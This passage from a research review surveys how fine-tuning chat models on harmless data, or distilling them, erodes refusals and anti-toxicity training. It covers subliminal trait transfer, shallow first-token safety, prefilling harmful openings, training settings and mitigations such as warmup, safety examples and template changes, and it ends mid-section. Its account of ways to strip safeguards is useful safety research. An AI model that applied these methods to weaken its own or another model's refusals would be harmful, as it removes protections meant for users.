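The student's step therefore cannot point away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. The prompts affect $J$, and therefore affect how far the student moves in that direction. This fits Askin and colleagues' finding of smaller transfer through mathematics, although their students took many steps rather than one.

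The argument requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. In experiments with number sequences, Cloud and colleagues found transfer only between models with the same base or closely matched ones. Konig and colleagues warn that their results apply to distillation within a model family. Most developers, like Budathoki and colleagues, distil a large model into a smaller one with different parameters. The argument gives no reason to expect a hidden trait to transfer in that case, though a visible one still could. In Tang and Yen's experiment, students picked up a teacher's attitude to human safety from correct answers to science questions, even though teacher and student had different base models.

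Hidden transfer may also depend on the use of LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on number sequences from a copy of the model instructed to love a particular animal. The student's preference for that animal was strongest at intermediate sizes of LoRA's added matrices and disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). In one experiment, a student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves, the chosen animal, up to 50.4% of the time when tested with the same prompt. Without a system prompt, the highest rate was 13.1%, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

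Nief and colleagues studied preferences for animals, trees and bands, which might behave differently from a tendency to comply with harmful requests. But Konig and colleagues and Askin and colleagues both trained their students with LoRA, so neither experiment shows whether an unsafe teacher would have the same effect when a developer trains all of a student's parameters.

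## Fine-tuning safety-trained chat models on harmless data

Most of the safety loss that Budathoki and colleagues measured seems to come from fine-tuning itself, with or without a teacher model. Researchers documented this effect in October 2023 and still disagree about its cause. Some think safety training changes little beyond the first words of an answer, while others blame the content of the fine-tuning data or the training settings.

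### Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, started with two chat models that refused nearly all harmful requests, Llama 2 Chat 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned each on Alpaca's data and, separately, on Dolly. For Llama, they updated all parameters in one pass through the data, using the officially recommended settings. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where they could choose only the number of passes.

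The safety test used 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. Other researchers now use this collection, called HEx-PHI. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the rates below count only answers rated 5. The system prompt was the same before and after fine-tuning.

| Harmful compliance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
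| Llama 2 Chat 7B, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

After training on Alpaca, Llama complied with 53 requests, up from one, an increase far too large to be chance. It still refused most requests. By comparison, training on 100 openly harmful examples raised its compliance rate to 80.0%.

Qi and colleagues also tried a learning rate 2.5 times as high, which made each training step change the parameters more, and tried using fewer examples per step. Both changes generally increased harmful compliance, but making more passes through the data did not reliably increase it.

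The loss of safety was uneven across topics, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning among the weakest categories in both models and on every dataset. The researchers suggest that the original safety training may have covered these topics less well, or that the pretraining data differed between topics.

When Lyu and colleagues repeated the Alpaca experiment with Llama, the model became no better at following instructions, as measured by AlpacaEval, so a developer would have had little reason to train it this way. Their own experiment with school mathematics problems is more realistic, because Llama's accuracy rose from 20.3% to 33.4% as its refusals weakened.

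### Newer small models

The effect has not clearly shrunk since 2023. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several chat models on Dolly and tested them on AdvBench. Llama 2 Chat 7B complied with 16.0% of the requests, Phi-3 (3B) with 49.0% and Qwen2.5 3B with 63.5%.

Yet when Budathoki and colleagues distilled the same Qwen model on Dolly, it complied with only 5.9% of AdvBench requests. They trained with LoRA and scored responses with a judge model, whereas Kim and colleagues updated all parameters and seem to have scored responses by keyword matching. LoRA probably explains part of the gap, since it reduced Llama's rate from 16.0% to 3.7% in Kim and colleagues' tests.

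Results from 2026 vary just as widely. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), training on only 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised a Llama 3 chat model's harmful compliance to 75.4%. Two other versions of the model, which had complied with none of the test requests beforehand, reached 85.7% and 59.6%. But *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the damage from ordinary harmless data as comparatively modest in tests of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Differences this large between studies would make any trend over time hard to see.

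Fraser and colleagues repeated every training run with different seeds and found that harmful compliance rose substantially in every case. They describe the two open models as instruction-tuned, but their footnotes link to the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. If the footnotes are right, these models had little safety training to lose, and harmful compliance rose mostly because they learned to answer requests.

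The starting model can affect whether fine-tuning makes unsafe answers more or less frequent. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) built chat models from the Llama 2 7B base model, using UltraChat dialogues with or without safety examples. They then fine-tuned both versions on Alpaca's data and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to HEx-PHI requests.

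| Safety examples in the original training | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% |
| About 7,700 | 3.3% | 32.3% |

The same data made one model slightly safer and the other much less safe. The gap between them fell from 60 points to 23, so a little over a third of the benefit of safety training remained.

### The first few tokens of an answer

Llama 2 Chat 7B begins 96.1% of its answers to HEx-PHI requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that current safety training mostly teaches such openings. If $y$ is a harmful answer to a request $x$, its probability splits into two factors:

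$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_{\le k} \mid x)\; p(y_{>k} \mid x, y_{\le k}).$$

The first factor is the probability that the model produces the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and the second is the probability that it then produces the rest. Training can make the whole answer very unlikely by lowering only the first factor. If later fine-tuning raises that factor again, little else prevents the model from giving the answer.

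The researchers tested this by fixing how the models began their answers. When they made the Llama 2 base model start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmful-compliance rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though it had no safety training. When they made the chat model start with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, its rate rose from near zero to 42.1%.

One proposed explanation is that harmless data weaken safety because of how the training answers begin. Llama 2 Chat tends to open harmless answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in many datasets start directly with the content. The model's predictions are therefore least accurate for the first few tokens, so training changes it most at those positions, which is also where its refusals begin.

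Most of the damage occurred in the first 10 training steps, which fits this account. On SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations and their summaries, Llama's harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in those steps and reached only 25.5% after more than 600. On a dataset of database queries, it reached 13.6% after 10 steps and 14.9% at the end of training.

As a further test, Qi and colleagues changed the training loss to protect the early tokens. With $p_S$ for the model in training and $p_0$ for the original chat model, the loss on a training answer $y$ is

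$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right).$$

Its gradient at each token is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t \log \frac{p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right).$$

This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than under the original model. A larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token's log-probability has risen by 2, the weight is about 0.04 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.90 for later ones, so learning has nearly stopped for the second to fifth tokens.

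They combined the constraint with a warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps. They also tested each measure alone:

| Llama 2 Chat 7B, harmful compliance | Before | Ordinary SFT | Warmup only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
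| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |

The combined method works well, but on harmless data the warmup alone works nearly as well. On the summaries, the constraint without warmup barely helped. Every weight is 1 at the first step, so the constraint cannot yet limit the change, and a few large early steps can undo the model's refusals before the constraint takes effect. The warmup also did not reduce performance on the three harmless tasks, whereas the full method lowered mathematics accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. The constraint matters far more when the training data are openly harmful.

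Safety training also holds up better under later fine-tuning when it teaches the model to refuse partway through an answer. Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 Chat extra training on 256 harmful requests. Half of the training answers began with harmful text and then switched to a refusal, and the other half were ordinary refusals. After fine-tuning on the conversation summaries, this model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests, compared with 23.4% for the model without the extra training. After fine-tuning on database queries, the rates were 3.8% and 15.4%. Some of this protection may come from the larger amount of safety training, rather than from the answers that switched to a refusal.

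*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to preference training. Its staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe text more strongly than standard DPO at nearly every token position. Averaged over three models, the suppression was 2.7 times as strong between tokens 20 and 100. This made the models less likely to continue a harmful answer when its opening was written for them, though that is a different test from whether safety training survives further fine-tuning.

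### Learning rate, batch size and averaging

The warmup result also supports a simpler explanation, that refusals disappear because the training steps are too large. Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause most of the loss of refusals. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data and number of batches combined before each update. They also tested a running average of the model's parameters. The results below are for AdvBench after training on Dolly.

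| Harmful compliance | Ordinary settings | Best settings found | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Phi-3 (3B) | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |

Llama still learned the new task with the better settings. Its MT-Bench score was 4.89 with them and 4.46 without. When Llama was trained on Alpaca's data, better settings lowered its harmful compliance from 18.5% to 8.1%, but its MT-Bench score also fell slightly, from 4.98 to 4.67.

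In another test, Kim and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to Llama's parameters. The model stopped refusing harmful requests well before it became much less useful. *When Safety Routing Breaks* likewise found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples damaged safety far more than it damaged two other skills the models had learned. Refusals seem to depend on a narrower range of parameter values than other abilities do, which would explain why large steps harm them first.

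The refusals may still be recoverable. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* suggests that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the parameter space without erasing it. That would be consistent with Budathoki and colleagues' finding of a refusal mechanism in two of their weakened students.

But better settings did not solve the problem for the newer models. With the best settings, Qwen still complied with 13.3% of AdvBench requests and Phi-3 with 18.3%, and both complied with about 66% of WildJailbreak requests. Calling the original settings "poor" is also harsh, since Qi and colleagues followed the official recommendations for Llama in 2023 and still measured 16.1%.

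A developer may also have a good reason to choose a higher learning rate, since *DataRx* (2026) found that it improved accuracy on most of the tasks tested. Mistral, the model with the weakest safety training in that study, lost much of its safety even at the lower rate. The paper suggests that earlier studies understated the risk because they used safer models and more cautious settings.

Running averages did better on AdvBench, but the published method is hard to interpret. If $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after step $t$ and $m$ for the share of the old average that remains, the formula is

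$$\bar\theta_t = m\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-m)\,\theta_t.$$

The best result used $m = 0.25$. After ten steps, the original model's direct share of the average is $0.25^{10}$, or less than one in a million. The average would be almost the same as the current model and should preserve very little of the original. Either the code differs from the formula, or the benefit comes from something else.

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite view to Kim and colleagues. It develops a theory that the trade-off between safety and capability has fundamental limits, which depend on the similarity of the data and the shape of the loss function. The two views are partly compatible, because bad training settings can make the loss of safety much larger than necessary even if some loss is unavoidable for a given model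 and task.

### Resemblance to safety data or harmful data

Another explanation, proposed by Hsiung and colleagues, is that refusals weaken faster when the later fine-tuning data are similar to the original safety data. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers trained their own models on safety examples that were more similar to each later task, less similar to it, or randomly selected.

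The models with less similar safety data ended up safer, but often by only a few percentage points. With 5,000 safety examples, the Llama 2 7B versions gave unsafe answers 39.7% of the time after fine-tuning on Alpaca if the safety data were dissimilar, 41.3% if random and 44.7% if similar. With 1,000 examples, the random version gave the most unsafe answers, at 56.3%, so the results did not always follow the predicted order.

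The largest difference was 10.33 points, between two 13B models fine-tuned on conversation summaries. But the versions with similar safety data already averaged 16.7% unsafe answers before that fine-tuning, against 10.3% for the others, so more than half of the final gap may not have come from it. The amount of safety data seems to matter more than its similarity, since 7,700 examples led to a lower rate of unsafe answers after fine-tuning than 1,000 or 5,000 did.

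Kim and colleagues found the reverse pattern in a smaller comparison of three harmless datasets, where the one most similar to a collection of safety examples did the least damage. But they doubted that similarity could explain much, because all three similarity scores were close to zero.

Other researchers think that some harmless examples affect a model much as harmful ones do. The damage does depend on which harmless examples are used, and *DataShield* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on 1,000 low-risk examples could end up safer than the original chat models.

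A related possibility is that any unfamiliar data can make a model less safe. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but trained Llama 3.2 1B on answers it had written itself. Harmful compliance rose far less than with the original answers, and after one pass on the Dolly questions it fell slightly. LoRA and the other mechanics of training were the same in both cases, so they can't be the main cause of the increase. The result also fits the explanation based on early tokens, because a model's own answers begin with words it was already likely to produce.

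### Cases in which refusals survived

Fine-tuning does not always weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 1.1 7B on the same three harmless tasks as Llama, and its harmful compliance rose from 1.8% to at most 2.9%. The model still learned the tasks, with its mathematics accuracy, for example, rising from 28.5% to 63.3%. They used a quarter of Llama's learning rate, so either the model or the learning rate could explain the small increase in harmful compliance.

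Llama 2 Chat also kept its refusals in one of Lyu and colleagues' experiments, after training on ChatDoctor, a medical dataset, with the plain chat template. The rate at which it gave the most harmful kind of answer fell from 4.50% to 3.05% on their 400 harmful requests and rose from 0% to 1.15% on AdvBench.

Kim and colleagues concluded that some datasets carry no safety risk, but they might have found more damage with a harder test. They trained Llama 2 Chat on examples from Orca, a dataset of detailed explanations by GPT-4, and measured a harmful-compliance rate of 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same model on OpenOrca, a related dataset, it complied with only 2.12% of AdvBench requests but 36.25% of their own requests.

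OpenAI's GPT-4o mini became safer after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it on Dolly or Alpaca. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards during or after fine-tuning, and the training log included a reference to a safety evaluation. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model would not have these safeguards.

### Mixing in safety examples

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless training data pass through toxicity filters, so screening for harmful content does not prevent this kind of erosion. The most common protection is to add examples of refusals to the training data. Four teams did this with the safety examples that Bianchi and colleagues published in 2023. Their tests and judges differ, so only the two figures within each row are comparable.

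| Model and harmless data | Without safety examples | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca (Qi and colleagues, 2023) | 31.8% | 19.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca (Hsiung and colleagues) | 32.3% | 21.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B, Alpaca (Kim and colleagues) | 18.5% | 9.8% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B, Dolly (Kim and colleagues) | 16.0% | 4.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, conversation summaries (Hsiung and colleagues) | 29.7% | 2.7% |
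| Llama 2 Chat 7B, school mathematics (Lyu and colleagues) | 11.0% | 0.3% |

Safety examples reduced harmful compliance in every case. They removed nearly all of it on the two narrow tasks, but only between a third and a half with Alpaca's data. This may be because a model can easily tell a harmful request from a mathematics problem, whereas Alpaca's varied instructions look more like the requests it has to refuse.

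Adding more safety examples did not always help. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 500 examples gave the 19.7% in the table and 1,000 gave 22.1%, both well above the original 5.5%. *DataRx* found that difficult safety examples protected all three models it tested better than easy ones.

Safety examples also protect less well against requests that look unlike them, as happened with Kim and Kim's student models. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 requests that start like a school mathematics problem and end with a harmful request. The original Llama complied with 4 of them. It complied with 22 after mathematics training, and with 14 when safety examples were added to that training.

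*AsFT* (2025) found that safety examples work well only within a narrow range of learning rates. It proposes limiting how far training can move the parameters in harmful directions, which protected the models over a wider range.

Another variant pairs the safety examples with a secret phrase, which the operator adds to every prompt when the model is in use. Hsiung and colleagues used such examples for only 1% of the training data and reduced unsafe answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca from 32.3% to 3.7%. But this method works only if the operator controls the prompt.

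### Different templates for training and use

Developers often use a safety prompt, a system prompt that tells the model to be helpful but avoid harm. Lyu and colleagues found that including this prompt during fine-tuning made Llama 2 Chat less safe than leaving it out. After training on school mathematics problems with the safety prompt, the model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 18.08% of their 400 requests, even with the same prompt in use. When they trained it without the prompt and added it only afterwards, the rate was 1.08%.

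This change lowered the model's accuracy on the mathematics problems to 30.0%, compared with 33.5% when the safety prompt was present throughout. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same change reduced harmful answers from 27.0% to 4.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. It also helped with requests disguised as mathematics problems. Llama complied with 5 of 100 such requests, compared with 14 after training with safety examples.

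Llama's mathematics accuracy and harmful compliance generally rose together during training, so stopping early to limit harmful compliance gave up some accuracy. When the prompts for training and use were different, harmful compliance stayed low throughout training.

The researchers say they don't fully understand why this works. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning weakens refusals most in the format it uses, so the model may still respond as it originally did to a safety prompt it didn't see during fine-tuning. As with distilling in plain text, users of an open model can undo the protection by changing the format, whereas the effects of a warmup or of safety examples are in the weights.

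## Toxicity in six small models before and after further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also undo a developer's efforts to reduce toxic language. Hawkins and colleagues measured toxicity in small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft at up to three stages: as a base model, after the developer's own instruction tuning, and after further training on Dolly, the set of everyday instructions that also weakened refusals. Most studies of erosion compare only the last two stages, but including the base model shows how much of the developer's improvement survived.

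### From base model to Dolly

Each model continued 2,400 prompts, writing one output of up to 50 tokens for each at temperature 0. The prompts comprised 1,000 chosen at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 rated severely toxic in that dataset, and 400 about race, gender, age or religion. An output counted as toxic if a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier scored it above 0.5. The last stage of training was one pass through the Dolly dataset with LoRA, on a single modest GPU.

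| Toxic outputs | Base model | After the developer's tuning | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Google's tuning removed about nine-tenths of Gemma 2 2B's toxic outputs, and training on Dolly reversed about nine-tenths of that reduction. Llama 3.1 lost a similar share of its improvement. Gemma 2B's toxicity ended 3.8 points above its base model's. The margin of error on that difference is about 1.4 points if we treat the prompts as a random sample, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it.

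Most of the toxic outputs were responses to the severely toxic prompts, which make up 42% of the test, a far larger share than in ordinary use. On the randomly drawn prompts, the rate of toxic outputs rose about sevenfold, from 0.5% to 3.7% for Gemma 2B and from 0.2% to 1.4% for Gemma 2 2B, but most outputs stayed non-toxic.

Llama 2 is the exception, with toxicity falling slightly after fine-tuning on Dolly. The paper's text gives the fall as 0.1 points, but its table shows a drop from 6.3% to 5.8%. The results for the separate groups of prompts support the table, adding up to 150 toxic outputs before Dolly and 140 after. Either way, the change could be due to chance. Llama 2's chat version was also the most toxic of the six, so further fine-tuning had less protection against toxicity to remove. Its refusals were more fragile, and weakened when Qi and colleagues updated all of the same model's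 parameters on Dolly.

Hawkins and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure variation between training runs. Five of the six Dolly-trained models have "4bit" in their names, which suggests that the researchers stored these models' parameters at lower precision than the originals. Lower precision might also affect toxicity, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the sixth model, Phi-3.5-mini, has no such label and its toxicity still rose by 2.5 points.

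### Models modified by the public

Hawkins and colleagues also tested two popular variants of each chat model from Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a modified model. They could not see exactly how most of the variants had been trained. The results for eight of the twelve were:

| Original chat model | Apparent purpose of the variant | Toxic outputs, original | Toxic outputs, variant |
|---|---|---|---|
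| Gemma 2 2B | Fewer refusals | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Fewer refusals | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Better German | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Better Chinese | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Better Italian | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Better Japanese | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 2B | Customer support | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | General preference training | 3.5% | 10.0% |

Three of the twelve variants scored more than three points higher on toxicity than their originals, and none was clearly less toxic overall. No variant's documentation reported a safety test, so a user could not have known which ones had changed.

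Altering the Gemma model to refuse less raised its toxicity rate only from 0.6% to 0.8%, or about three more toxic outputs in 2,400. If refusals had kept the original rate low, removing them should have moved it towards the base model's 6.6%. The model had apparently learned to continue these prompts without abuse, and still did so when its refusals weakened. Fine-tuning the same original model on Dolly, a dataset not designed to reduce refusals, raised its toxicity rate to 6.0%.

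This inference depends on the variant refusing less, which Hawkins and colleagues did not test. A variant's label is weak evidence that it does. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public variants of Llama 3.2 1B with Meta's chat version on five sets of harmful requests and attacks. The variant altered to refuse less scored only 1.9 points lower for safety than Meta's version, a smaller drop than for a variant trained to write code.

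Fraser and colleagues give more direct evidence that toxicity and refusal are separate. They asked two models trained on Dolly for insults to use on a relative at Easter dinner. The judge counted both answers as compliance, but Perspective API scored the Llama model's answer at 0.040 and the Mistral model's at 0.899. When asked for abuse of Asian students, the Llama model refused and scolded the user for xenophobia, but its refusal scored 0.548, high enough to count as toxic.

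Compliance with harmful requests varies as unpredictably among public variants as toxicity does. Of the seven Llama variants that Han and Takahashi tested, one scored 14.2 points lower for safety than Meta's chat model and another scored 6.2 points higher. The seven averaged about 3 points lower, while Han and Takahashi's own average of 4.9 points lower includes Meta's base model. Variants of Qwen3 1.7B showed no loss of safety on average. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so these averages do not describe public variants in general.

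### How DPO lowers toxicity

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied what training against toxicity changes inside a model, which helps explain why toxicity might return. They trained GPT-2 Medium, a base model with 355 million parameters, using DPO, the form of preference training behind Zephyr. Each training pair had a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same Wikipedia sentence. On 1,199 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text, the average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

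As a model processes text, each layer adds to a running list of numbers, $x$, from which the model finally predicts the next token. Part of each layer is a block of neurons, and its contribution is

$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x).$$

Neuron $i$ adds the vector $v_i$ to $x$, and $k_i$ determines which values of $x$ activate the neuron. The function $g$ leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. Adding $v_i$ makes some tokens more likely and others less likely.

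Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish toxic from non-toxic comments, then looked for neurons whose $v_i$ pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these neurons made swear words or insults more likely. DPO barely changed their vectors or the rest of the model, and every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its values before DPO.

After DPO, the toxic neurons became active less often. Many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted $x$ by an offset $\delta$, so that it no longer matched those neurons' $k_i$. Suppose $k_i \cdot x$ is 2 before DPO and the offset lowers it by 3, to −1. With GPT-2's version of $g$, the activation falls from about 1.95 to −0.16, and the neuron almost stops promoting its toxic tokens even though $v_i$ is unchanged. Making these neurons active again returned toxicity to its original level.

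In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, found this account incomplete. They repeated the training on GPT-2 and three newer base models. They then took each original model and set only its 256 most toxic neurons to the activations those neurons had after DPO. If DPO reduced toxicity mainly by quieting those neurons, this should have produced most of the reduction.

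| Average toxicity | Before DPO | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

Lee and colleagues' explanation works best for GPT-2, the model they studied, and even there it covers less than a quarter of the effect. To find the rest, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron's push towards toxicity had changed:

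$$\Delta_i = (m_i v_i - m_i' v_i') \cdot \hat{w}.$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction scaled to length one, and the primes mark values after DPO. A positive $\Delta_i$ means the neuron pushes $x$ less towards toxicity than before. Only 52% to 58% of neurons had a positive value, and the others pushed $x$ more towards toxicity. DPO reduced toxicity through a small surplus of helpful changes, spread across hundreds of thousands of neurons in the larger models.

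DPO's helpful changes made neurons that point away from toxicity more active and those that point towards it less active. When Yang and colleagues copied only these changes into the original models, toxicity fell about as far as it had with DPO, and further in GPT-2 and Mistral. This is less surprising given that they had selected neurons that reduced the push towards toxicity and left out all those that increased it.

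In *GloSS over Toxicity*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) also doubt that a few neurons account for a model's toxicity. Suppressing the toxic neurons in GPT-2 lowered its average toxicity by less than 0.08, but reversing the signs of activations so that all the neurons pushed away from the toxic direction brought toxicity close to zero. The researchers conclude that toxicity comes from the combined effect of many neurons, along a few directions that the layers share.

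Lee and colleagues had obtained a larger reduction, from 0.453 to 0.305, by subtracting a single toxic neuron's vector in the last layer. The two results are compatible because switching a neuron off removes only its own contribution, while subtracting a scaled-up copy of its vector can also cancel the contributions of other neurons that act in the same direction.

### Why suppressed toxicity could return

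The two accounts of DPO differ on which neurons matter, but in both, the model keeps its ability to write toxic text. Yang and colleagues describe this ability as "merely thinly masked" and suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the network could expose it again. DPO penalises large departures from the original model, which preserves fluency but probably also keeps the changes small.

Further fine-tuning could cause such a disruption, and the loss on Dolly's answers would not correct it. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) likewise describe the effects of DPO and similar methods as superficial and easy to undo by fine-tuning. They propose training a model until toxic and non-toxic continuations produce similar internal activations.

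This explanation may not fully apply to the six models that Hawkins and colleagues tested. Lee and Yang and their colleagues trained base models on toxicity pairs alone, whereas Google, Meta and Microsoft tuned the six models for many purposes at once. Neither mechanistic study tracked the neurons through later training on harmless instructions. Tracking them in Gemma 2 2B would show whether fine-tuning on Dolly reverses the same small changes.

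A broader theory predicts a return to the base model's behaviour, a tendency that *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls elasticity. The paper found that chat models tuned against their safety training quickly go back towards what they learned in pretraining.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this to the amount of data, since pretraining uses vastly more text than safety training. It also predicts, counterintuitively, that models with deeper safety training revert faster. The Gemma models fit that prediction, because Google's tuning had cut their toxicity by the largest proportions and it then rebounded the most. But Dolly's harmless instructions are not the opposite of safety training, so the theory may not apply to them directly.

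Hawkins and colleagues suggested two explanations but tested neither. Further fine-tuning may undo the developer's tuning, in which case a model's toxicity should move towards the base model's rate. Or the model may learn new behaviour from Dolly, in which case different models trained on Dolly should end up with similar rates.

Their results fit the second explanation somewhat better. Toxicity in the six chat models ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before fine-tuning on Dolly and from 5.8% to 8.8% after it. Among the four models with a known base rate, Gemma 2B had the lowest base rate and ended with the highest toxicity, while Llama 2 had the highest base rate and ended with the lowest. Forgetting alone would not produce that order. Four models are too few to settle the question, but training the base models on Dolly as well would be an easy further test. If the Dolly data determines the final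 rate, the base and chat versions should end up with similar toxicity.

Training on Dolly's direct answers may also have made the models less likely to comment on a toxic prompt or decline it, and more likely to continue it in the same tone. Hawkins and colleagues did not count refusals or comments, so their results cannot distinguish this effect from a change in the language of the continuations.

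### Later tests and a narrow classifier

Later studies repeat parts of this experiment. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* supports the first-stage result that chat models are less toxic than their base models. With toxic prompts, the toxicity probability fell from 98.75% to 62.79% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 99.50% to 79.26% for Mistral 7B. With non-toxic prompts, it fell from 20.33% to 2.58% for Llama and from 21.67% to 4.67% for Mistral.

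Hawkins and colleagues also found that Meta's tuning made Llama 3.1 less toxic, but their rates on severely toxic prompts were only 14.0% before tuning and 7.2% after. The studies use different prompts and ways of counting, and the RoBERTa classifier, unlike Perspective, can miss insults and profanity that don't target a group. The low percentages in the three-stage table therefore don't mean that the models rarely swear or insult people. Dolly's effect on that kind of language could be larger or smaller than its effect on hate speech.

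Fraser and colleagues' mixed results with Dolly are weak evidence that safety training erodes in the second stage. The researchers apparently started from base models, so the rise in Mistral's toxicity may not be a loss of earlier safety training.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) fine-tuned models in a similar way, with one pass through Dolly using LoRA, but measured the harmfulness of their answers to HEx-PHI requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness rose substantially, to 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and to 0.20 and 0.22 for two larger Qwen2.5 models. Pruned versions, from which the researchers had removed some parameters, reached only 0.04, 0.08 and 0.15 after the same training. This fits the idea that removing part of a model's harmful ability lasts better than suppressing it, at least for harmful requests.

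Hawkins and colleagues kept outputs short and recorded only one continuation per prompt, at temperature 0. A model that writes abuse in one in ten sampled continuations could score as non-toxic on every prompt, and a rise to three in ten might not show up.

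## Adding safety training to distilled models

A developer whose distilled model answers harmful requests can train it again on safety data. Several teams have done this with the R1-Distill models and other small chat models, and most made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests. Some retrained models lost more than half of their score on a hard coding test, while others lost almost nothing. In one experiment, however, training a student model on a safer model's answers to harmful prompts made the student about four times as likely to comply with harmful requests.

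### SafeChain

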